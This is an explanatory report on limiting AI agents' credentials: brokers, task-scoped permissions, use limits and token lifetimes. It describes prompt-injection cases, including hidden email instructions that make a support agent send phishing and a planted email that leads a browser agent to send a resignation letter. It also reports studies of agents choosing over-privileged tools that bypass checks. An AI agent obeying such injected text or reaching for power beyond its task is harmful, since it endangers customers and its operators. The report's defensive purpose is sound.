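The vault makes a long-lived token harder to steal, but it doesn't shorten the token's life. A thief who finds another copy on a developer's laptop can use it for as long as before, so the company still has to rotate the token. The vault makes rotation easier because the company can replace one stored copy instead of searching for eight copies on each machine. The company can also disable a connector to cut off the agent without waiting for a token to expire.

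### A harmful email sent without stealing the token

Suppose the company lets its ticket agent answer customers by email and keeps the mail token in a broker. An attacker writes to the support address, and the message contains hidden instructions:

1. The instructions tell the agent to offer recent customers a refund and include a link to a fake login page.
2. The agent names the mail connector and submits the messages.
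3. The broker sees that the requests are going to the right mail server and adds the token.
4. The server accepts the token and sends the messages from the company's real address.
5. The agent receives confirmation, which doesn't contain the token.

The customers have received a convincing phishing email even though the broker has worked as designed. Neither shortening the token's lifetime nor tying it to hardware would have helped, for the same reasons as with the injected request for salary messages. Some part of the system would have to check the email's recipients and content, or let the agent reply only to the person who wrote in, to stop the attack.

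*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar attack that OpenAI found on its own browser agent. The company's automated attacker planted an email in a test user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. The agent was working in the user's logged-in browser, so it didn't need to see a password or token.

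OpenAI then trained the model against such attacks, and Zenity Labs reports that the updated agent detected this one. However, OpenAI doesn't expect prompt injection to ever be fully solved.

### Ways around the destination check

Destination binding checks which service receives a request, but not whose account the data goes to. An attacker could open an account with the same ticket tracker and put its API key in the hidden text. The agent could then use that key to upload customers' complaints to the attacker's account. The ticket tracker would be on the approved list, and the upload would not use the company's own key.

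CapSeal blocks this by rejecting requests in which the agent supplies its own authorization header. DataRobot's *Credentials should never reach the model* recommends the same rule and adds that the agent must have no direct route to the internet. Otherwise the agent can bypass the broker and use any token it finds or receives, and the broker won't log those requests. DataRobot sells software for running agents, but the argument doesn't depend on its product.

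Even without a key, an agent can send out the data it has read. OpenAI warns developers to approve only domains that attackers can't use to receive stolen data. That rule is hard to follow for a site like GitHub, where anyone can open an account. Pluto Security reviewed Anthropic's managed agents and praised the vault, but found that the agents had unrestricted internet access by default. A company that kept this setting would protect its credentials, but an injected agent could still send customer records anywhere.

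OpenClaw, the agent in Okta's tests, now offers destination binding too. According to OpenClaw, its proxy replaces a placeholder with the secret only when a request goes to an allowed host. But the user has to enable the proxy, and the software still puts some stored values directly in the environment of the commands the agent runs.

### A wallet that signs proofs

In *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) of Accenture Labs propose a credential wallet that holds a user's signed credentials and private keys in a separate process. The agent can ask the wallet to prove something to a service but can't retrieve the credentials.

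In Subramanian and Sengupta's example, a user gives a group of agents $5,000 to plan a holiday in Paris, of which the flight agent may use $1,500. When the flight agent finds a seat, the flight service sends a one-time challenge. The wallet checks its policy and answers with a signed proof that, for instance, the user has enough money. They recommend that the wallet send this proof directly to the service and tell the agent only whether it passed, so that the proof never enters the model's context. The wallet should also give the same message for every refusal, or an attacker could learn its rules by trial and error.

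Corvic's broker adds an existing key to a request, and anyone who obtains that key can reuse it. The wallet produces a new proof for each challenge, so a stolen proof is much less useful. But the service has to support these proofs, whereas a broker works with the API keys that most services already accept. The ticket agent's company could adopt a broker today, but it could use a wallet only if the makers of its ticket tracker added support.

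The agents in the Accenture design also carry tokens that define what each agent may do. One way to revoke a token is to have it expire after about five minutes and refuse to renew it, but the agent could then keep working for up to five minutes after the user withdrew permission. Revocation would take effect sooner if the service checked each token as it arrived, but this would slow every transaction. A broker can refuse an agent's next request without either drawback, because every request already passes through it.

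A hijacked agent can also misuse the wallet by requesting proofs that its policy allows. Subramanian and Sengupta suggest limiting how often an agent can ask and having the user approve each proof. They haven't tested the wallet, so there is no evidence yet on how well these measures would work or whether users would read the requests.

### The broker as a target

Moving keys into one broker also gives attackers one place to look for them. Jin and colleagues call their broker a "high-value target" and suggest running it in a protected area of the processor. Their prototype doesn't run there, and its guarantees don't cover an attacker who has full control of the machine.

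Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, had such a breach in 2024. Its Spaces service runs applications for users and stores the secrets those applications need to call other services. The company said in its *Space secrets leak disclosure*, which BTW Media dates to 31 May 2024, that it had detected unauthorized access and suspected that the intruder had reached some of these secrets. It revoked a number of the Hugging Face tokens among those secrets. It couldn't revoke keys for other companies' services, so it advised users to replace any key or token they had stored.

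Hugging Face didn't say how many secrets the intruder took or whether anyone used them. No agent leaked anything, so the incident is evidence about storing many customers' keys together, not about prompt injection. Hugging Face removed tokens that belonged to whole organizations, because they made actions hard to trace, and began using a key management service, which controls the encryption keys that protect stored secrets. This encryption works much better against a thief who copies the database than against one who controls the program that decrypts the secrets.

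Similar breaches occurred in 2026. According to Secure Blink (2026), the AI evaluation company Braintrust told all its customers in May to replace their model API keys after someone broke into the cloud account that stored them. Trend Micro found that in the April breach of the hosting company Vercel, an intruder with internal access could read any stored credential that customers hadn't marked as sensitive.

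Using a broker can still be the better choice. Suppose a company has 200 agents with one key each, and each key has a 2% chance per year of leaking through its agent. The company can expect to lose four keys a year. If a broker stops all those leaks but has a 1% chance per year of a breach that exposes every key, the expected loss falls to two keys a year, though a breach would mean replacing all 200 at once. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has published good estimates of the real ones.

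Splitting the keys among several brokers limits the damage from a break-in at any one of them. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare system that runs a separate proxy beside each agent. If each proxy holds only the keys its agent needs, an intruder who breaks into one gets only that agent's keys, although a flaw in the proxies' shared software could expose them all.

A broker on the agent's machine also needs protection from the agent. According to OpenClaw, its built-in store doesn't encrypt secrets and relies on file permissions. Those permissions may not stop an agent that runs commands under the owner's account from reading the secrets. Running the broker under a separate account would block that access.

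Short-lived credentials would also limit what a thief gains by stealing from a broker, as they would have at Railway. For services that accept signed identities, the broker can request a short-lived token for each task and store no permanent key. It will probably still hold static keys for other services, so the company should know in advance how to replace all of them quickly.

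## Least privilege for one task: Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

A credential broker hides the ticket agent's key, but a hijacked agent can still ask the broker to do anything the key permits. A company can reduce that risk by giving the agent only the permissions it needs for its current task and removing them when the task ends. *The Agent Access Model*, written by Silverlock for the internet company Cloudflare, sets out a design for this. The design is a reference architecture, so it describes the parts a system should have and what each must guarantee, but leaves the detailed engineering to others. Silverlock reports no tests of it, and Cloudflare sells the kind of network and computing services it would run on.

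### How the model sets a task's permissions

The model treats each run of a task separately, so a job that runs every night gets a new credential every night. Someone first writes a task template, which lists the operations and resources the task may use. When a run starts, a component called the Access Engine works out which permissions appear in all of the following:

- the task template
- the rights of the person or system that started the run
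- the rights of the agent service
- the policies of the organization and of whoever owns the data.

Silverlock calls the result the capability ceiling. Suppose the ticket agent's template lets it read the support inbox, create tickets and close tickets. The agent can't close tickets if the employee who starts the run can't, and it can't delete tickets even if the employee can, because the template doesn't include deletion.

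An identity broker then issues a credential that names the agent, the employee and the task, and expires by the end of the task. The credential is sender-constrained, so a stolen copy is useless without a key that the model never receives.

The Access Engine checks each action, even when the agent has a valid credential. The program around the model, called the harness, builds the complete request, including the recipient and any other details that affect its reach. The engine checks that request against the ceiling, and the harness sends exactly what the engine checked. Otherwise an agent could get approval for a reply to one customer and then change the address. A separate network control limits which sites the agent can reach, in case it gets around the harness.

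### Why renewal can't restore a permission

The agent's permissions can shrink during a run but never grow. The company decides in advance which events, such as reading financial records, remove permissions and which permissions each event removes. Silverlock calls this the Trust Ratchet.

When the agent requests protected data, the harness fetches it but keeps it from the model until every control has confirmed the new restrictions. If any control doesn't respond, the model never gets the data. Without this wait, an agent making several requests at once could send the data out through a connection that was about to close.

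The agent's permissions are C minus R, where C is the ceiling and R is the set of permissions removed so far. C stays fixed for the whole run, and R can only grow. When the harness renews an expiring credential, the system checks both again, so the new credential can't permit anything the ratchet has removed. If renewal checked only C, a hijacked agent could recover a lost permission by waiting for its credential to expire.

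Renewal can't extend the task's maximum lifetime either. Suppose a task may last ten minutes and each credential lasts four. A credential renewed at minute eight expires at minute ten, not minute twelve. If credentials could outlast the task's limit, an intruder who controlled the agent could keep renewing them indefinitely, as METR's intruder might have done with short-lived tokens.

Even a person can't restore a removed permission during the run. Someone has to authorize a new task, which starts in a fresh, isolated environment. Protected data passed to the new task keeps its restrictions unless an authorized step first lowers its classification.

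### An injected instruction in the finance example

In Silverlock's example, an agent checks a company's accounts every night. It collects a settlement report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team's channel. Its template also lets it open support cases for certain exceptions. One ledger entry contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case.

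| Stage | What the agent may do | What planted text could do |
|---|---|---|
| The run starts | Fetch the report, read two ledgers, open a support case, post a summary | Nothing, unless it came in with the starting prompt or saved memory |
| The harness receives the report and holds it | Read the ledgers, post a summary | Nothing, because the model hasn't seen the report |
| The model reads the report and ledgers | The same | Make the agent try to open a support case, which the harness refuses |
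| The agent posts its summary | The same | Possibly make the summary wrong |
| The run ends | Nothing | Nothing |

The attack fails because the ratchet removed access to support cases when the processor's report arrived, before the model read any of the financial data. The network control also blocks the agent if it tries to connect to the processor directly. Expiry doesn't stop the attack, because the planted text reaches the model while its credential is still valid. The ceiling doesn't stop it either, because it included support cases.

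The summary contains a status and some totals, has no free-text field and can go only to the finance channel, so the agent can't paste the account history into it. But if the model does the comparison itself, planted text might still cause it to wrongly report that the accounts match. Silverlock also acknowledges that data could leak through an approved destination compromised by an attacker, or through any route the controls don't cover.

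The ratchet also blocks legitimate work here. The agent loses access to support cases before it has compared anything, so it can't report a real discrepancy to the processor in the same run. The company would need a second task for that, with an authorized step that decides which details may be sent.

The model assumes that each run has one fixed set of rights, which doesn't suit an agent that answers a whole team in a shared channel. If Alice is allowed to see revenue figures and Bob isn't, the agent could reveal them to Bob in an answer that draws on Alice's documents. Silverlock calls this an open problem. A company can run the agent separately for each person or limit it to what everyone is allowed to see, but either choice makes a shared agent less useful.

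### A small test of task-scoped permissions

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tested task-scoped permissions, though not Cloudflare's design. It used a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, and six tasks from AgentDojo, a simulated environment for testing prompt injection. Each task ran under both a broad set of permissions and a set limited to that task.

When the agent's input contained an injection, attacks succeeded more often with broad permissions than with narrow ones, by 58 percentage points in one comparison and 33 in another. Narrow permissions didn't clearly reduce the agent's ability to do its job, but the test was too small to rule out a large effect. One task never exposed the agent to the injection, and the agent didn't complete another task in any condition.

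The test's permissions also didn't limit how many times the agent could take a permitted action. A ticket agent with permission to email a customer could send that customer a thousand messages.

### Limits on use in SafeHarness

*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a limit on how many times an agent can use each tool. At the start of a session, the system issues a signed token for each tool the agent may use. By default, a token expires after ten minutes or 50 uses, whichever comes first. If a hijacked agent could send one email per second, the time limit alone would let it send 600, but the use limit would stop it at 50.

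Fifty is still far too many for an agent that should answer one customer. With a limit of one, the phishing attack on the company's recent customers would reach only one of them, if each message could have only one recipient. A use limit is much weaker for reading data, because one request can return a lot, as the Salesloft thief's did. The use count also has to carry over when the credential is renewed, for the same reason that a removed permission must stay removed.

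The tokens are one part of SafeHarness. It also filters incoming text, has a language model check suspicious actions, and can restore files to an earlier state after an attack. Lin and colleagues tested the whole system on the first 200 tasks of a 2,000-task safety benchmark, with five kinds of attack. These are the attack success rates for agents running on the model DeepSeek-V3.2 in its non-reasoning mode:

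| Type of agent | No protection | Safety instructions only | SafeHarness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 49.2% | 38.7% | 26.4% |
| Agent with a second agent as critic | 39.4% | 29.2% | 20.2% |
| Agent that saves skills it has learned | 60.9% | 53.0% | 38.0% |

SafeHarness did best in every row, but at least one attack in five still succeeded. For the single agent, a paragraph of safety instructions accounted for almost half the improvement. The tools were simulated, another language model judged the results, and the attacks weren't tailored to SafeHarness.

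The experiment provides very little evidence about expiry or use limits. Its figures measure all the defences together, and the single agent took at most five steps per task, so it could hardly have used any tool 50 times.

SafeHarness also differs from Cloudflare's model by restoring lost permissions. After detecting an attack, it withdraws the most dangerous class of tools, and it withdraws more after further detections. After five safe actions in a row, it gives one class back, so a false alarm doesn't cripple the agent for the rest of the session. But a hijacked agent could read five harmless files and then try again, whereas the Trust Ratchet would withhold the permission until the run ended.

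### Authorizing an exact payment

A tool token can allow one payment without restricting the amount or recipient. OAuth scopes usually have the same weakness, because a bank can ask a customer to allow transfers in general but not a transfer of $100 to Bob. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose PAuth, a system that derives the exact permission from the user's request.

Suppose a user tells an agent to check their Citi credit card balance and, if it is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from their Chase account:

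1. The user signs the request, and the agent's software sends it to both banks.
2. A language model at Chase translates the request into simple code. Ordinary software turns the code into a rule that allows a payment to the Citi card of exactly a quarter of the balance, and only if the balance is over $1,000.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed message that the agent can't alter.
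4. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 to the card. Chase checks Citi's signature and the calculation, then makes the payment.

If planted text makes the agent request $301, or a payment to someone else, Chase prompts the user before doing anything. An attacker can't easily influence the rule, because Chase's language model receives only the signed request and descriptions of the available tools, not the web pages or emails that the agent reads.

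Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them adapted from AgentDojo. PAuth blocked all 634 calls that they made to depart from the tasks, for example by changing a recipient or skipping a condition. It let 71 of the 100 tasks run as originally worded without interrupting the user. The other 29 left out details or told the agent to find them in a file or web page. After the researchers rewrote the tasks to include those details, all 100 ran without interruption. Translating a request cost between $0.002 and $0.038 on average, depending on the model, and each service involved has to pay this.

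"Blocked" here means that PAuth asked the user for permission. Some users would say yes, so the result doesn't show that all 634 attacks would fail. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, but a person who is used to approving them may not notice a harmful one. PAuth at least makes a harmful request easier to spot, because it asks about a specific payment and rarely interrupts a task that the user has fully specified.

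PAuth suits payments better than it suits the ticket agent. It can't predict text that a language model will write, so it treats such text as a mismatch and asks the user. The ticket agent writes a new description for every complaint, so an employee would have to approve each one. The services also have to install PAuth, or the company has to run a trusted proxy that holds its OAuth tokens and does the checking.

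### How often agents choose more power than they need

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite evidence that agents don't reliably choose the least powerful tool for each job, which makes some of these controls more important. Across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases.

The figure comes from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026). Each scenario gave an agent a task and six simulated tools, any of which could complete it. Three of the tools had limited privileges and three had more than the task needed. In one scenario, the agent had to change an employee's manager in the company's records. It could use the normal personnel system, which checks and logs the change, or write directly to the database and bypass the checks.

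In the test, the first call to each limited tool failed by design with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. A choice counted as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three limited ones. The smallest models did worst, with rates of 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 were below 10%, so the headline figure probably overstates the problem for the strongest models.

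GPT-5.2 made an over-privileged choice in 53 scenarios. It started with a powerful tool in only five of those, and in 35 it switched to one after two limited tools had failed. An expired credential may look to an agent like another temporary failure, so short credential lifetimes could push some agents toward tools they don't need. The harness can avoid this by renewing credentials without showing the model an error.

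None of these scenarios involved an attacker, so the rates don't measure how often prompt injection succeeds. But they show that a company can't rely on the model to avoid a powerful tool. If the database tool is outside the task's ceiling, the model can't use it even if it tries to.

Agents choose over-privileged tools somewhat less often when told how powerful each tool is. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran 544 scenarios on eight models and added a label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10". The labels reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points. On most models, though, the labels alone mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool until the limited ones had failed. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege worked better. In the best case, the share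 of tasks that an agent completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. Because almost half the tasks were still not completed that way, Parkinson and colleagues recommend the labels as a supplement to enforced limits.

### The cost of narrow permissions

Narrow permissions can easily block legitimate work, so how a company narrows them matters at least as much as how far. *SkillScope* (2026) tested two ways of restricting the add-on skills that agents use. Simply removing the excess privileges left agents able to complete only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks. With SkillScope's finer restrictions, they could complete all 249, although 13 no longer gave equivalent output.

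Someone also has to write the templates. Silverlock points out that a company needs one for each kind of task, not for each run, so a single template covers a nightly job for years. But whoever writes it has to predict how the agent will do the work. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that two plans for the same task can need different permissions. One might read sensitive files on the company's own systems, while another sends data to an outside service. A template that allows both plans gives the agent more access than it needs, but a template that allows only one fails if the agent picks the other.

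Cloudflare's model uses records of earlier runs to improve its templates. If many successful runs never use a permission, the system suggests removing it. If the same refusal keeps causing legitimate runs to fail, it suggests adding the permission. A person has to approve each change, because an unused permission may be there for a rare emergency, and an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine. Silverlock applies approved changes only to later runs, so an attacker can't use this process to widen the permissions of a task in progress.

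Templates work poorly for a general assistant whose next request could be almost anything. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that software could instead work out the permissions for each task. Companies settled for broad job roles because nobody could reissue an employee's access for every task, but an agent's task arrives as text that a program can read. The paper found this approach feasible but not yet ready for companies to deploy. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that attackers could target this step, using a manipulated prompt to request broader permissions than the user intended. It recommends judging these systems on the attacks they stop, the actions they wrongly refuse, and the burden they place on users.

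Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose a more flexible arrangement, in which the agent starts with very few permissions and can borrow more for a limited time, within bounds its owner sets. Each loan uses up part of a budget, and more powerful permissions use up more of it. In their simulation, an agent fixing a failed software build borrowed write access only after it had found the fault, and held it for six minutes instead of 20.

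In a second simulated task, a hijacked agent obtained temporary read access to eight private code repositories before its budget ran out. It couldn't publish what it read, because a fixed rule barred a session from writing anywhere public once it had handled both untrusted text and private data. The same rule would stop the agent from moving private code into a public project at a developer's request, unless the owner approved an exception. The simulation uses numbers chosen to illustrate the design, so they don't show how real agents would use such a budget.

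Silverlock suggests starting with one agent that has a well-defined job, and the ticket agent is a good candidate. Every run needs the same few operations, so the company could write one short template that lets the agent read one message and create one ticket in the complaints queue.

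## Proposed limits on token lifetime for tool use and high-risk actions

A task template defines what the ticket agent's credential can do, but the company still has to choose how long the credential lasts. Several authors have proposed maximum lifetimes for different classes of agent credentials, ranging from 30 seconds to two hours. The products that issue tokens have their own limits, which are not always compatible with these proposals.

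### Figures in the Agent Authorization Profile

*Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026) gives the most detailed figures. It proposes that an OAuth token also carry details about the agent, its task and its permitted actions, and that services check them on every request.

The section headed "Token Lifetime" contains no numbers. It tells authorization servers to "Limit token lifetimes according to risk level", for example by giving less time to tokens whose use is frequent or could do serious harm. They should also have rules for expiry and for differences between computers' clocks. The numbers come later, in a set of guidelines:

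| What the token permits | Recommended lifetime | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Reading public data | 60 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Reading internal data | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Low-risk changes | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| High-risk changes | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Executing or deleting | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |

The proposed token lifetime is 15 to 60 minutes for ordinary tool use and five minutes for high-risk actions, meaning those that are costly or hard to reverse. The draft includes an action named "execute.payment", so payments presumably count as high-risk.

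For the ticket agent, the recommended maximum token lifetimes would be 30 minutes for reading the support inbox, 15 for creating tickets and five for deleting them. If one token covered all three actions, it would have to expire within five minutes to meet every limit. A company that wants longer lifetimes for routine work would have to issue separate tokens.

Cruz also recommends several reductions in token lifetime. An ordinary bearer token should last half as long as a sender-constrained one. If an agent passes some of its authority to a helper, the helper's token should last half as long as the agent's, and each level of a long chain of helpers should reduce the lifetime by another quarter. Applied one after another, these reductions would cut a 15-minute lifetime to less than three minutes.

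The order of the rows makes sense, but Cruz gives no test or calculation to support the numbers. The draft's own sample token lets an agent create draft articles in a publishing system. That looks like a low-risk change, for which the maximum is 30 minutes, but the token lasts an hour.

Authorization servers don't have to follow AAP's figures, because AAP is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the standards body behind OAuth. Anyone can submit a draft. Each is valid for at most six months and carries a notice that it should be cited only as "work in progress". Cruz, an independent author, submitted version 00 of AAP in February 2026, and it expired on 6 August. Its first page lists "Standards Track" as the intended status, which reflects the author's hope rather than an IETF decision.

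### Other proposals and the limits in products

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026) is a draft with more industry support, written by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues from companies that include AWS, OpenAI and Okta. It requires an agent's credential to have an expiry time and recommends that the credential be short-lived, but doesn't specify how short. The lifetime can depend on the condition of the agent's environment, so a company could give an agent on a developer's laptop less time than one on a locked-down server. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys "an antipattern". This is also an individual draft, not a standard, and it expires on 7 January 2027.

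Kasselman and colleagues also require that the language model never have access to the agent's credentials, a requirement that a credential broker can meet.

*Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) proposes the shortest lifetimes. A2A lets agents from different makers exchange tasks. In July 2025 it had no maximum lifetime for tokens used in sensitive transactions, so a leaked token might have worked for hours or days. The paper proposes that these tokens last between 30 seconds and five minutes, and expire earlier once used. In its example, a user approves $1,000 for a hotel, $500 for a flight and $50 for a taxi, and the bank issues a five-minute token that works only for those payments.

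They cite earlier research on smart homes and other connected devices to support short lifetimes, but don't explain why the range starts at 30 seconds. That may be too short for their own example, in which a bank issues the token before asking the user to confirm by text message or fingerprint. A 30-second token might expire while the user looks for their phone.

Gupta's *Token Management for AI Agents* recommends lifetimes of 5 to 15 minutes for ordinary agent tokens and accepts 30 to 60 minutes if the token is sender-constrained. Gupta has built identity software for years and says these lifetimes work in production, but he doesn't publish measurements.

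Okta requires access tokens to last at least five minutes, for agents and all other programs, though it plans to lower this minimum for agents. Changing the lifetime on an authorization server affects every program that uses that server, so a company may want a separate server for agents.

On AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, a program can temporarily take on a role, a set of permissions. The resulting credentials last one hour by default and can last as little as 15 minutes. According to AWS's *API AssumeRole*, an administrator can set a role's maximum from one to 12 hours. If a program uses one role's credentials to take on another role, the second role's credentials last at most an hour. AWS also issues temporary credentials to long-term user accounts, which last 12 hours by default and up to 36.

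Gupta's *Credential Lifecycle for AI Agents* reports defaults for two other systems. In Google Cloud, a token that a program gets in exchange for an outside identity lasts one hour. SPIRE, open-source software that issues identities to programs, also defaults to one hour, but its developers recommend five minutes for a type of token that nobody can revoke. The longest default is 24 hours, for tokens in CORAL, a framework through which agents find and pay each other, according to *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025).

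| Source or product | Kind of figure | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Cruz, ordinary tool use | Proposal in an expired draft | 15 to 60 minutes recommended, 30 to 120 at most |
| Cruz, high-risk actions | Proposal in an expired draft | 5 minutes recommended, 10 or 15 at most |
| Kasselman and colleagues | Proposal in a current draft | "Short-lived", with no number |
| Louck and colleagues, sensitive operations | Proposal in a research paper | 30 seconds to 5 minutes |
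| Gupta | Practitioner's advice | 5 to 15 minutes, or up to an hour if sender-constrained |
| Okta access token | Product minimum | 5 minutes |
| AWS assumed role | Product minimum, default and maximum | 15 minutes, 1 hour, and up to 12 hours |
| AWS credentials for a user account | Product minimum, default and maximum | 15 minutes, 12 hours and 36 hours |
| Google Cloud exchanged token | Product default, reported by Gupta | 1 hour |
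| SPIRE identity | Product default, reported by Gupta | 1 hour |
| CORAL token | Product default, reported by Louck and colleagues | 24 hours |

Some of the proposed limits are shorter than AWS or Okta allows. AAP allows at most ten minutes for deletion, but credentials for an AWS role must last at least 15. Okta can issue the five-minute token AAP recommends, but not the two-and-a-half-minute token AAP calls for when a service accepts only bearer tokens. Okta supports only the very top of the range proposed by Louck and colleagues, and AWS supports none of it.

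A company in this position can narrow the token's permissions instead. AWS lets a program attach an extra policy when it requests temporary credentials, and that policy can only remove permissions. The policy could, for example, limit a 15-minute credential to deleting one file, which is much safer than a five-minute credential that can delete all of them.

Default token lifetimes probably affect more agents than minimum lifetimes do, because developers in a hurry leave the setting alone. AWS's one-hour default is twice AAP's maximum for low-risk changes.

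### A 40-minute task with three token lifetimes

Suppose the ticket agent spends 40 minutes on Monday morning working through the weekend's complaints. It receives a token when it starts, and its software renews the token whenever it expires, until the work is done.

| Token lifetime | Renewals | Longest a stolen copy can work | Average, if the theft comes at a random moment in the task | How long the last token outlasts the task |
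|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 7 | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 0 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 2 | 15 minutes | 8.1 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 0 | 60 minutes | 40 minutes | 20 minutes |

With 15-minute tokens, for example, the agent gets a new token at minutes 15 and 30, and the last one expires at minute 45. A stolen 60-minute token stays valid for a long time on average because the agent never replaces it during the task. If it is stolen at minute 20, halfway through the task, the thief can use it for 40 minutes.

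Shortening the token lifetime from 60 minutes to 15 adds two renewals and cuts the average by about 32 minutes. Shortening it further to five minutes adds another five renewals but cuts the average by less than six more minutes. This fits Gupta's view that the benefit of shorter lifetimes eventually levels off, and for this task a 15-minute lifetime already provides most of that benefit.

Gupta recommends renewing a token in the background about a minute before it expires, so that renewal doesn't delay requests. With five-minute tokens, the agent would then renew nine times instead of seven, and the last token would expire a minute after the task ended. With 15-minute tokens, it would still renew only twice, and the last would expire at minute 43.

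The table assumes that the attacker gets only one token. Suppose the agent reads a hostile email at minute 16 and posts its token where the attacker can see it. The stolen token works for another 4 minutes if tokens last 5 minutes, 14 minutes if they last 15, and 44 minutes if they last 60.

But the email's text may stay in the model's context and make the agent post every new token too. The attacker then has access for 24, 29 or 44 minutes, depending on the token lifetime. Five-minute tokens still help, but mainly because access ends with the task. If the agent ran all day, the attacker could have access all day with any of the three lifetimes.

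### Renewal load and clock error

Renewing five-minute tokens takes little of an agent's time. Gupta calculates that an agent would need 12 renewals an hour, which take 1.2 seconds in total at a tenth of a second each. He advises against going below five minutes, because renewals would then slow down agents that make many calls in quick succession.

That reason looks weak by his own arithmetic. Renewing a one-minute token would take six seconds an hour, and renewing a 30-second token would take 12 seconds, which is a third of one percent of the agent's time. If the software renews tokens in the background, renewal would hardly delay the agent.

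The load on the authorization server is a better reason to avoid very short token lifetimes. With 10,000 agents running, the server would handle about three renewals a second for 60-minute tokens, 11 for 15-minute tokens, 33 for five-minute tokens and 333 for 30-second tokens. Large systems can handle that, but more renewals mean more chances for one to fail. If one renewal in 1,000 failed and the software didn't retry, about two in every 1,000 40-minute tasks would fail with 15-minute tokens, and about seven with five-minute tokens.

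Authorization server outages are more serious when tokens are short-lived. If the server goes down for ten minutes, every agent with five-minute tokens has to stop. Assuming renewals are spread evenly, about two thirds of agents with 15-minute tokens and a sixth of those with 60-minute tokens would need to renew during the outage. Kasselman and colleagues present automatic renewal as a way to remove the risk of downtime from expired credentials. It prevents downtime caused by someone forgetting to replace a credential, but it makes every agent depend on the authorization server.

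Clock error limits how short a token's lifetime can be in practice. A service decides whether a token has expired by comparing the token's expiry time with its own clock. If that clock runs a minute fast, a 30-second token looks expired when it arrives. Services therefore often accept tokens briefly after they expire.

Cruz allows a clock tolerance of up to five minutes. At the full five minutes, a 60-minute token works for 65 minutes, which hardly matters. But a five-minute token works for ten minutes, twice as long as intended, and a 30-second token works for five and a half minutes, 11 times as long. A company that wants very short tokens has to keep its clocks synchronized and reduce the tolerance to a few seconds, or the extra renewals will bring little benefit.

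The service also has to enforce token expiry on connections that are already open. Louck and colleagues cite a GitLab flaw, CVE-2025-1198, in which an open connection kept accepting a token after it had been revoked. The same could happen with an expired token if the service checks tokens only when a connection opens. For example, if an agent with a five-minute token listens for new messages for an hour, the service has to check the token again or close the connection when the token expires.

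### How fast attackers use what they steal

The case for very short-lived tokens is that they expire partway through an attack. According to Gupta, a thief who steals a credential has to find out what it gives access to, list what is there, copy the valuable parts, move on to other systems and arrange a way back in.

AI agents may help attackers steal credentials faster. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in September 2026, describes an attacker who planned, built and ran a mass credential theft in under six hours. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the attacker had first broken into an organization's cloud systems and then put together a team of agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of prewritten instructions.

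According to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*, the agents scanned for vulnerable systems, collected credentials, fixed technical problems and switched between network addresses without human intervention. They took thousands of other parties' credentials. The requests came from legitimate addresses because they were sent from the first victim's systems.

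The six hours measure the whole campaign after the break-in, not the time between the theft of a particular credential and its use, which could have been seconds. The figure is still evidence against day-long tokens. A 24-hour token stolen as soon as it was issued, in the first hour of such a campaign, would have worked for about 18 hours after the campaign ended. A one-hour token would have expired by then, though the attacker could have used it first. The case gives no reason to prefer a five-minute lifetime to a 15-minute one.

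A simple calculation shows when that choice would matter. Suppose a thief copies a token the moment it is issued and first uses it after a random delay. If the delays follow an exponential distribution (short delays are the most common and long ones increasingly rare) with an average of m, the chance that the thief uses a token of lifetime L before it expires is

1 − e^(−L/m).

Three invented averages give these results:

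| Token lifetime | Average delay of 10 seconds | Average delay of 10 minutes | Average delay of 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 95% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 5 minutes | Almost 100% | 39% | 1% |
| 15 minutes | Almost 100% | 78% | 4% |
| 60 minutes | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 15% |
| 24 hours | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 98% |

A five-minute token fails half as often as a 15-minute one against a thief who takes about ten minutes, perhaps a person reading through stolen text. Any lifetime up to an hour gives decent protection against a slower thief, but even 30 seconds is too long if a program tries each token as it arrives. Nobody has published good data on how common each kind of thief is in attacks on agents, so there is no firm basis for choosing a single best lifetime.

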